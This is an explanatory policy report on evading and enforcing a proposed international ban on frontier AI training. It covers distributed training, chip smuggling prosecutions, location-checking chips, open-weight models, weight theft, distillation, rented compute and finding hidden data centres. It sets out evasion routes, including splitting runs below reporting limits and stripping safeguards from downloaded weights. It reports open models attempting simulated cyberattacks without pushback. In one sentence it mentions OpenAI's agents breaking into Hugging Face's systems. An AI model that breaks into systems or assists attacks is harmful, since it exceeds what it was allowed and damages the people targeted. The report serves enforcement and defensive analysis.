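Large companies study distributed training because a single location may not have enough electricity for their next data centre. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96 percent of the speed it had achieved at one. Google is also interested in reliability. Its paper *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes separate groups of chips that never wait for one another. Once enough groups have sent their changes, a central program merges them. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent breakdowns, the chips spent 40 percent of their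 time on useful work when run as one group and 86 percent when split into sixteen.

A government that cheated could copy this arrangement with a handful of hidden sites, fast private links and staff under its control. It would lose little efficiency, but each site would be large enough to be detected in other ways. Splitting the training also makes the project harder to stop, because the run continues when one site disappears. Rahman therefore advises inspectors to visit all the suspected sites at the same time.

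Volunteer training projects accept almost anyone. In June 2026 the company Pluralis Research ran one that trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most of which had consumer graphics chips. Each machine held only one of the model's seven stages and passed compressed results to the next. Although contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, the system achieved 63 percent of the efficiency of H100s in a data centre. The training used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a thirtieth of the Strict Threshold.

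Such projects escape registration but do not try to hide. They have to advertise for participants, and a government can send someone to join. Most also depend on a few central services. One program admits every machine to the Pluralis run, and Covenant-72B relied on a public blockchain and Cloudflare storage. The authorities would know about a banned run of this kind, and if the organisers and central services were within their reach, they would have a place to start in stopping it.

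The evader in Rahman's simulation would need as much money as a company and as many sites as a volunteer network, and would have to keep every site secret. No public experiment has tested this combination.

### Would this end control through chips?

Epoch AI argues that if enforcement depends on finding large data centres, distributed training lets runs below a certain size escape the rules, and that this size is rising. Rahman agrees that the gap is growing and that existing technical countermeasures are insufficient. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, a 2026 opinion article in Fair Observer, goes further. It cites the Pluralis and Covenant runs as proof that training no longer needs a billion-dollar facility, and says the objections about feasibility, cost and scale have been defeated. Both runs used less than 10^24 FLOP, so they are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

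Rahman and MIRI still believe that a ban could be enforced, because an operation spread across many sites leaves more traces than a single site. Electricity use would be a poor clue, since sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts before cooling, which is a lot for a home but ordinary for a small business. Purchases are more revealing, because the evader needs more chips than a single data centre would for the same result and has to obtain them without alerting the authorities. Somebody also has to rent the rooms, install the machines and repair them.

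While training Llama 3.1-405B, Meta recorded about one hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of chip operation. At that rate, the 75,000 chips in Rahman's largest configuration, spread across 4,706 buildings, would have about 36 failures a day. The 101 sites of the GPT-4 run would have five or six a week. A project just large enough to pass the Strict Threshold would have about one every two months, and two technicians could handle the repairs.

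A run that rivals a leading company's therefore leaves many traces, while one that barely breaks the rules leaves few. MIRI's April summary assumes that an illegal network would need tens of thousands of sites, each with visiting technicians who might talk. Rahman's later figures range from two sites to 4,706. For now, the small runs matter less because the ban leaves better models in use than those runs could produce. That would change if training methods kept improving, because two sites could then train a model that takes a hundred sites today.

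Who is evading the ban matters as much as the size of the run. Rahman rates rewards for informants and a register of chips that report their own location as highly effective against private groups. Against a state, he rates the rewards low and the register medium, and he rates no other measure above medium. A government can hide purchases in a military budget, house the machines on its own bases and punish employees who talk. It also has less reason to accept the losses that come from splitting training among a thousand tiny sites, since it may be able to hide a few bigger ones.

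## How do controlled chips reach forbidden buyers?

A hidden project of any size must first get chips, and the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China is the best available evidence of how hard that is. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but on 3 December 2026 he conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which chips go astray among "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

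### Four American cases

Federal prosecutions give the most detail about how the trade works, though much of it is still allegation.

The first convictions came from a Houston investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu's company had been inactive for ten years when, in October 2024, he began buying Nvidia H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina. By May 2025, he and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Companies and people with ties to China funded the scheme with more than $50 million in transfers, KEDT reported in *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

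About $50 million worth of chips reached China. *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips to China*, in Covering Katy News, describes the investigation. In February 2025 the Commerce Department stopped 32 chips in Atlanta. In May an undercover agent at a New Jersey warehouse watched workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, and the next day agents seized over $30 million of equipment. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025, and the court set his sentencing for February 2026. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan over linked schemes, and both pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

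The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro, an American manufacturer that is not itself a defendant. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office named Steven Chang, and a broker named Willy Sun. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the three had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers and pose as their final user. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of these servers went on to China, a figure that covers only a few weeks in April and May 2025.

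The Commerce Department took the first known step against the scheme by holding shipments to the buyer, long before the charges became public, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Inspections did little to stop the scheme. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's warehouse, but prosecutors say the team was looking at non-working replicas. That December a camera recorded Sun and others moving serial-number stickers the day before a government inspection. Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, The Indian Express reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers with Nvidia chips to China*. His sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang remains at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment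 to China* (2026).

In a smaller case in Tampa, Florida, prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li created an estate agency, Janford Realtor, as a front for buying chips. They say it never completed a property deal. Fortune (2026) reports that 400 of Nvidia's older A100s went to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two later attempts, one with ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other with 50 H200s, which the government was seeking to have forfeited in May 2026. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants across five cases, including this one and the other three described here. It reports guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excludes key evidence, but doesn't match most of them to a particular case.

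The most recent arrest was on 1 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer Servers* (2026), announced three charges against Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles. The charges are unproven, and the public evidence is mostly bank records and emails. A packing list showed 27 servers with H100s, bought for about $7.6 million, going to Kuala Lumpur. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), a co-conspirator then allegedly emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. At the price of those servers, with eight chips in each, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s, five times what a hidden project would need to match GPT-4's training run in a year.

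The four schemes resemble one another. A company that looks legitimate orders the servers and names a user in the United States or in a country that needs no licence. The goods usually pass through Southeast Asia, where somebody repacks or redirects them, and then continue to China. The buyer is the least convincing part of the scheme. One was a dormant firm with a vacant office and another was an estate agency with no sales, and neither had an obvious use for such chips. Prosecutors say the buyer in the Super Micro case had nowhere to store or use most of what it ordered.

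Investigators have relied on ordinary police methods, such as seizing cargo, checking bank records, working undercover and using informants. An anonymous tip started a Singapore fraud case that widened into an investigation of 22 people and companies, PC Gamer reported in *Singapore case of fraudulent AI chip shipments to China*.

### How many chips get through?

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated the size of the trade by multiplying the number of Chinese sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Both numbers are very uncertain. Epoch AI, which reuses their ranges, puts the number of sellers at 38 to 150 and each seller's yearly sales at about 200 to 12,000 chips.

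Epoch AI also used a second method, based on reports of diverted chips. It counted the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 700,000 from the method based on sales. Epoch AI's combined estimate would be about a third of all AI computing power in China.

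| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| MIRI's draft | Up to 2025 | None given | 100,000 to 1 million H100s |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates overlap, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward, and Epoch AI's selling-side calculation uses the CNAS ranges. Epoch AI averages the results of its two methods, which produces a narrower range than either method alone. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two methods are largely unrelated.

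Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of known diversions. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China, and Huang told senators that Nvidia had found no proof that it did. The United States nevertheless put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed Over China Diversion*. Without Megaspeed, the list's total would fall to about 170,000 H100-equivalents.

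Other counts cover only part of the trade. The Financial Times found that smugglers brought over $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, traced 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips in about six months. The $13.4 million is less than 2 percent of what the Financial Times reported for three months, and C4ADS considers its totals almost certainly too low.

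### Why prosecutions don't reveal the share caught

Court records don't include shipments that nobody noticed, so they can't establish what share of diverted chips is detected. Epoch AI assumes that the authorities and the press detect about a quarter, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on what share of it the known cases are assumed to represent. Suppose known cases account for 150,000 chips that actually reached China. If those are 80 percent of the total, smugglers have moved about 190,000 chips; if they are 10 percent, smugglers have moved 1.5 million.

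Counting prosecutions over time doesn't solve the problem either, because a rise could come from more smuggling or from more investigators. Cases also appear late. Prosecutors charged Lui in late September 2026 over shipments made mostly in 2023 and 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Two very large schemes dominate the list, so a third, undiscovered one would change the total more than dozens of small convictions would.

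Detecting a scheme is also easier than stopping the chips. A repeat offender has to avoid notice every time, and one arrest can reveal years of earlier deals, but by then most of the chips may be gone. Operation Gatekeeper did better than most operations, since prosecutors say they prevented about $100 million of further exports. Under a ban, a conviction two years after delivery could come too late, because even a modest hidden cluster could finish a banned training run in that time.

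### Could a state make its own chips?

Smugglers work at the end of the supply chain, where many companies buy and resell servers. The earlier stages depend on very few firms, chiefly Nvidia for design, TSMC for manufacture and ASML for the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, made mostly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory, and a company such as Super Micro builds them into servers.

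A rogue state would need either the ability to carry out every stage of chip production itself or a supplier willing to break the ban. Nearly all states lack both. Even an old-fashioned chip factory depends on imported machines, specialised chemicals and engineers who know the process, and a foreign supplier can withhold spare parts.

China is the exception, although its industry still lags. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, makes chips at the "7-nanometre" level, several generations behind TSMC, and equipment controls have kept it there, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Council assumes that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, makes 800,000 of them in 2025 and 4 million in 2027, which it calls very aggressive. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. The research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic and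 expects SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. That could supply tens of millions of Huawei's AI processors a year if SMIC made nothing else, but SMIC has other customers and the processors would also need memory.

A ban would need to monitor China's chip industry even if that industry is too small to overtake Nvidia, because the number of chips matters more than China's share of world output. The highest public estimates put Huawei's 2025 production at about 400,000 chips. If each did 60 percent of the work of an H100, the year's output would equal 240,000 H100s, or 150 times as many as a project would need to match GPT-4's training run within a year.

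American control over ASML and TSMC can slow Chinese chipmaking but can no longer prevent it. If China joined the ban, inspectors would therefore need access to its chip factories, as they would to TSMC's. If it stayed out or withdrew, it could keep making chips and supply other states outside the agreement.

Buyers can also cheat at the factory. A front company could order chips of its own design from TSMC and pass them to somebody else, and many analysts believe that Huawei obtained processors this way. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this problem. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that chip factories and packaging plants need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. This control is more promising than most, because it applies to a few large companies before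 the chips disperse.

### Which controls would catch more?

Sales records are the cheapest way to track chips after they leave the factory. But if a buyer lies about who will use the chips, the seller's records will list them in the wrong country. The records become useful when investigators compare them with other evidence. C4ADS found diverted shipments in trade data, and comparing Megaspeed's imports with the servers at its sites revealed a gap of 50,000 chips.

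End-use checks, in which an inspector visits the stated user, need to be stricter than they were in the Super Micro case. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads stickers can mistake a replica for a server. Switching on a random sample would have exposed the replicas in that case. Better still, each chip could prove its identity with a secret key built into its circuits, which can't be removed like a sticker. Before a sale, sellers could also ask whether the buyer has a building and enough electricity for the machines.

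The American government has recently relied more on licences for transit countries. Since November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and meets reporting rules. A separate requirement covers the United Arab Emirates. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 figures but used only 1 percent of the chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia, Both Pledge Compliance and Cooperation*. Most of this gap had an innocent explanation, since companies often book a purchase in Singapore and have the goods delivered elsewhere, but it shows that an invoice is poor evidence of a chip's location.

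Licences will make the familiar routes harder to use, but smugglers can choose others. C4ADS traced shipments through Vietnam and India, which are not among the five countries. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, the Commerce Department has said that it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them. That threat might persuade governments to act against evasion even if they have so far seen American export controls as another country's law.

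Repairs offer another clue, because chips fail and a smuggler's customer can't easily send them back to Nvidia. *Over $1 Billion of Nvidia AI Chips Smuggled Into China*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that repair firms in Shenzhen handle up to 500 smuggled chips a month. At the failure rate Meta recorded, 500 faults a month would correspond to about 34,000 chips in constant use. This estimate is crude, because many faults don't require a repair shop and some owners replace broken chips instead. Repair shops could also tell investigators who owns the smuggled chips, if the local government wanted to find out.

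### Chips that report their location

Location checks would reduce the need to trust buyers. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. The server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

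If a chip replies to a server within five milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres of that server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in China. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster.

Estimating a chip's location from signal delay works well for export controls, which depend on what country the chip is in, but a ban would require knowing which building it is in. Someone who moved chips from a declared data centre to a hidden one across town would still pass a test with a 500-kilometre margin. A trusted server inside the declared site could reduce that margin, but only to a few kilometres at best, because the equipment itself adds delay.

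An owner can also disconnect a chip or try to extract its key. If a chip didn't reply, the authorities would at least know that they should investigate and who last had it, though not where it had gone. Older chips are harder to cover because their owners would have to install new software, and smugglers would have a strong incentive to refuse.

The Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported chips, has support in both American parties, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. Huang told senators that Nvidia has introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in *Çip kaçakçılığından evlilik dışı ilişkiye!*. American authorities have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in to its AI chips from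 abroad* (2026). Trackers can expose a smuggling route, but one hidden in the packaging is useless once somebody repacks the server.

### What would carry over to a ban?

Chip smugglers today have an unusually good market. Their customers include large companies and universities, and selling restricted chips is legal inside China. In 2024, American reporters found more than 70 distributors, and by another count nearly 100 shops, openly offering them. Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a modest premium for contraband.

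American policy has also been inconsistent. On the day prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump allowed sales to China of the H200, one of the models Hsu had smuggled. From December 2025 to May 2026, his administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, about twice as many as Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in two years.

A ban enforced by both the United States and China would remove much of this market. China would have to outlaw possession of undeclared clusters and close the shops that sell chips openly. Transit countries that joined would enforce their own law as well as America's. New chips would come only from monitored factories, so smugglers would lose the steady supply they now divert. They would have to take chips from declared sites or find some that the first count of chips had missed.

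Scarcity would raise prices. At the draft's 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, 1,600 H100s cost about $50 million. A tenfold rise would bring that to $500 million, which a government could afford but few criminal groups could. A small group would also lack a friendly state to shelter its dealers, and any new supplier might be an informer.

Higher prices would tempt more people to sell, however. A hundred owners who each stay at the draft's 16-chip cap together hold 1,600 H100s, and private deals between them would be the hardest to detect because the draft's rules on small sales are loose. Small shipments matter too. Janford's 400 A100s were a minor item in Epoch AI's list, but they equal about 126 H100s, nearly eight times the cap. A ban on superintelligence has less room for error than export controls, which can succeed even if a shipment of that size gets through because they aim to slow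 a rival down.

Chips already smuggled into China are hidden from American exporters and customs officers, but many run in ordinary Chinese data centres, where the Chinese authorities could find them. The Chinese government could register most of them within the draft's 120 days, but if it chose to hide them, it would begin the agreement with several hundred thousand H100-equivalents that are recorded in American sales data as being in Malaysia or Singapore.

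## How could trained models and rented computing reach a banned group?

Unlike a chip, a trained model can be passed on without giving up the original, and anyone with a copy can make more at almost no cost. Inspectors who find 1,600 hidden chips can take them away, but if they find a copy of a model, they can't tell how many others exist. A ban on new training therefore doesn't remove models that developers have already released.

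A group that can't or won't train its own model from scratch can download, steal, imitate or rent one.

### Downloading an open-weight model

Downloading published weights is the easiest way, and it is legal. A developer that publishes weights can no longer watch what users do, ban a customer or withdraw the model. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone who holds the weights can often undo that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute. Safeguards hardly hindered the institute's tests of open models.

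The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access. Epoch AI measured an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The 2026 gap was 8 points on that index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag is somewhat longer for cyberattack skills. AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on long simulated attacks against company networks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models from four months earlier, and on the long attacks it matched one from nearly seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer result from October 2026 that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

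These figures depend on a few models and their release dates, so one strong release can change them. They also don't show how much capability a lag of a few months can represent. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights within days.

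Even with this lag, downloading makes many secret training runs pointless. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 152. A hidden project that used 1,600 chips for a year to reproduce GPT-4 would have a much worse model than one it could have downloaded for free.

A ban would largely freeze the gap between open and closed models. Open models now catch up with a given closed model within months because their developers keep training new ones. Epoch AI estimates that several recent open models took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI's draft would forbid training new ones with that much compute. The best open model on the first day of the ban might therefore remain the best for years.

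That would help defenders. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when people with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A ban could extend that time from months to years, provided the closed weights stayed secret and nobody found much better training methods. But developers could still publish weights while governments negotiated, and every strong model they released would stay in circulation throughout the ban.

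Any effective defence has to come before a model's weights are published. A government can test the model and ask its developer to keep the weights private if the results are alarming. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, but it doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. After publication, governments can press websites to remove the weights, which would deter casual users but wouldn't affect people who already have copies.

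Restricting open models also hurts defenders, who can run them privately and adapt them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

### What hardware does a copy need?

A downloaded model is useful only to someone who can run it, and the main requirement is enough fast memory to hold the weights:

memory for the weights = number of weights × bytes per weight

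Developers can round each weight to store it in fewer bytes, but this makes the model somewhat less accurate. The table applies the formula to models of different sizes. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) gives the figure of 2.8 trillion weights for Kimi K3.

| Model | Weights | At 2 bytes each | At 1 byte each | At half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, 2025) | 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
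| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 336 GB |
| A trillion-weight model | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

MIRI's draft lets an owner keep up to sixteen H100s without declaring them. Together, these chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight and leave about 280 gigabytes for the working memory that each task needs. The smallest model in the table, at half a byte per weight, fits on a single H100. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

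Kimi K3 doesn't fit on 16 H100s, even at half a byte per weight. But at one byte per weight, it would fit on 50 of the older A100s, which the draft's cap also allows. Rahman's proposed memory limit would therefore also make it harder to run the largest open models in secret. A group could still split the model between two sites, because running a model needs much less traffic between chips than training does, although the draft would count the two sites as one cluster.

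With sixteen chips, the group can run one copy of a trillion-weight model. That copy can handle several tasks at once, but the tasks share the chips and the spare memory, so each one slows down under heavy use. A government with 10,000 hidden chips could run 625 copies, which would help with work that can be divided among them, such as searching software for flaws or carrying out AI experiments.

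Running a model also doesn't improve it. Its users can write better instructions or connect it to better tools, which the draft does not count as training. But they have to change the model's weights to change what it has learned.

### Why does further training need a lower limit?

The draft limits the training of new models to 10^24 FLOP and further training of older models to a tenth of that, because older models already have abilities that a new model would have to learn within its limit. Someone who begins with Kimi K2.5 has a model already trained with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate, and can use all the additional computation to improve what it does badly.

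Post-training can greatly improve a model, and Scher estimates that it usually takes less than a tenth of the pre-training FLOP. For a model of Kimi K2.5's size, a tenth would be roughly 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If old models came under the limit for new ones, their owners could repeat all of the post-training with better methods, but under the lower limit they could do only about a sixth of it.

A sixth is still enough for narrower changes. Training takes about six operations per weight for each word or word fragment in the text. A run just below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody has to report, could therefore train a 70-billion-weight model on about 24 billion words or fragments, equivalent to more than 100,000 books. A group that wanted to stop the model refusing requests or teach it a specialist subject would seldom need more.

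The limit applies to each run separately, and the draft's definitions contain no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A cheat could claim that 20 runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP were each too small to report, though together they would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues could fix this by limiting the total further training of each model. Inspectors could enforce that total at declared sites, but they would have no record of what an owner did with 16 chips in a private building.

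### Stealing the weights of a closed model

If a ban froze the gap between open and closed models, stealing a closed model would be the quickest way for a banned group to get capabilities that open models lack. At present, a stolen model loses much of its value within a year because open models catch up. Under a ban, it could stay valuable for decades, and thieves would have just as long to try to steal one.

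Nevo, Karpur and colleagues created the usual scale for judging a laboratory's defences against model theft in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which counts 38 distinct kinds of attack. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced state agencies. The report defines five security levels, each meant to withstand stronger attackers than the one before. Level 3 should stop organised criminals and disloyal employees, while Level 5 should stop the world's most capable governments when they make the theft a top priority.

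The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the leading AI companies at roughly Level 3. If that is right, an extortion gang would probably fail to steal a leading closed model, but a determined government might succeed. However, the rating is an outside judgment, and a company's overall level is a poor guide to how secure its weakest supplier or employee is.

Most companies accept that they need to protect weights. The August 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments to do so in 11 companies' published policies. But few companies have promised to keep states out. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, was the only one that said it wanted to, and it did not appear to be on track to do so in time. Google DeepMind's plans stopped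 at Level 4. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers a first version of detailed requirements for Level 5 that companies can work towards.

The size of the weights file makes it somewhat easier to protect. A thief could send 1,000 gigabytes in a little more than two hours over a connection of one gigabit a second, but would need about three months at one megabit a second. A laboratory could therefore limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, since a single user's answers are short pieces of text. That limit wouldn't stop an employee who can attach a disk, so the laboratory would also have to control who touches the machines and what they carry out.

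A government that hosts a leading laboratory could order the company to hand over the model weights and forbid the staff to talk about it, so it may not need to steal them. Corporate security is therefore a weak barrier against a host government that cheats on the ban. It does more to keep weights from foreign states and private groups.

Thieves may also want the unpublished methods behind a model. In 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about the company's technology. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that such knowledge is spread across source code, documents and people's memories, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. The report lists 44 kinds of attack that could be used to steal it. RAND thinks protecting this knowledge is manageable and that most leading developers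 may already take the basic precautions.

A hidden project that plans to train its own models could gain more from stealing training methods than from stealing weights. Stolen weights provide one model, while a better method reduces the compute needed for every later run. Developers differ by up to 61-fold in the FLOP they need to reach the same ability, so a few stolen ideas could replace thousands of chips. A gang that only wants to use a model would not need these methods.

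### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so it works even when the other model's weights are secured. A group can send a closed model a large number of questions and use the answers to train a small new model or an open-weight model it has downloaded.

A model trained by distillation learns only from the answers its teacher model gives. The Decoder suggested in a headline that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails American models so far in cyberattack. One possible reason is that the public versions of leading closed models have safeguards against such requests, so their answers would contain few examples of cyberattack. Epoch AI's figures fit this explanation, since open models lag by about four months overall but by six to seven in cyberattack. The figures would fit equally well if open developers had put less effort into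 cyberattack.

Under a ban, distillation would be the most likely way for the frozen gap between open and closed models to shrink. A group could take the best open model and post-train it on answers from a better closed one, using less than 10^22 FLOP on undeclared chips. The result probably wouldn't match the closed model in every field, but it might come close in the one the group cares about.

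The draft restricts such a student, like any other model, by the FLOP used to train it. A run below 10^22 FLOP could train a model with 8 billion weights on about 200 billion fragments of a teacher's text. At an illustrative price of $10 per million fragments, that text would cost $2 million, and the company selling it should notice such a customer. The company can look for accounts that ask questions in a systematic pattern, limit how much each account may ask, and hide the reasoning behind the teacher's answers.

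A group that trains its own model on the answers of a company's model (distillation) can respond to restrictions by spreading its questions over many accounts. Restrictions also make the service worse for honest customers, so companies have a commercial reason to limit them. If the group instead distills an open-weight model that it runs on its own chips, no company can notice, but the group gains only a smaller, cheaper version of a model it already has.

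### Renting a model or a data centre

A group can also pay to use a closed model without holding the weights. The provider still controls access, so it can check who its customers are, look for dangerous requests and close accounts. Many AI companies already watch for users who try to make biological weapons, according to Scher and colleagues, who are unsure how comprehensive this monitoring is.

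Intermediaries are a weak point. In April 2026 unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cyberattack skills, through a contractor's access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that this happened on the day Anthropic began a limited release. A company that restricts a model to trusted customers still depends on those customers to guard their accounts.

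A group that rented chips instead of a model could train whatever it liked if nobody checked. At the speed MIRI's draft assumes, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take one H100 about 280,000 hours. At $3 an hour, the run would cost about $840,000, roughly half the hardware cost of Rahman's two hidden sites. A thousand rented chips would finish it in 12 days instead of two years. Without controls on rented computing, few groups breaking the ban would bother to hide their own chips for a run of that size.

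The draft addresses this by requiring monitoring of declared sites, so a tenant would have to get a banned run past the monitors, just as the owner would. Scher and colleagues suggest that if renting to states outside the agreement still proved too risky, the coalition could also bar those states from using AI models over the internet.

Clusters below the cap are harder to control. A group could rent 16 chips from each of several owners and train one model across all of them. Together the chips would form a covered cluster, but each owner would see only one customer's small order. The draft could reduce this risk by requiring anyone who rents out AI chips to verify and record who uses them, however few chips they own.

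Identity checks have the same weakness as end-user checks on exported chips, because a front company can sign the contract and pass the access on. The Tech Portal reported in 2026 that the American government had begun to police who logs in to its AI chips from abroad. When access is rented, investigators have no cargo to intercept, but the provider has payment records and logs of when the chips were busy. The provider can also cut off access at once if it discovers the real customer.

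## Could a large undeclared data centre stay hidden?

A project that can't rent computing power has to house its own chips. A few servers fit in an office, but ten thousand chips need as much electricity as a factory, and nearly all of it turns into heat that the owner has to remove.

In an appendix to MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method of finding chips is at different cluster sizes. They give separate ratings for a government searching its own territory and for the other members checking its work. The table shows their ratings for the methods that rely on physical traces, paperwork and visits. A dash means they expect the method to be of no real help at that size.

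| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images, both searches | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring, at home | Somewhat | Somewhat | – | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring, from abroad | Very useful | Very useful | – | – | – |
| Supplier records, at home | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | Somewhat |
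| Supplier records, from abroad | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections, both searches | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |

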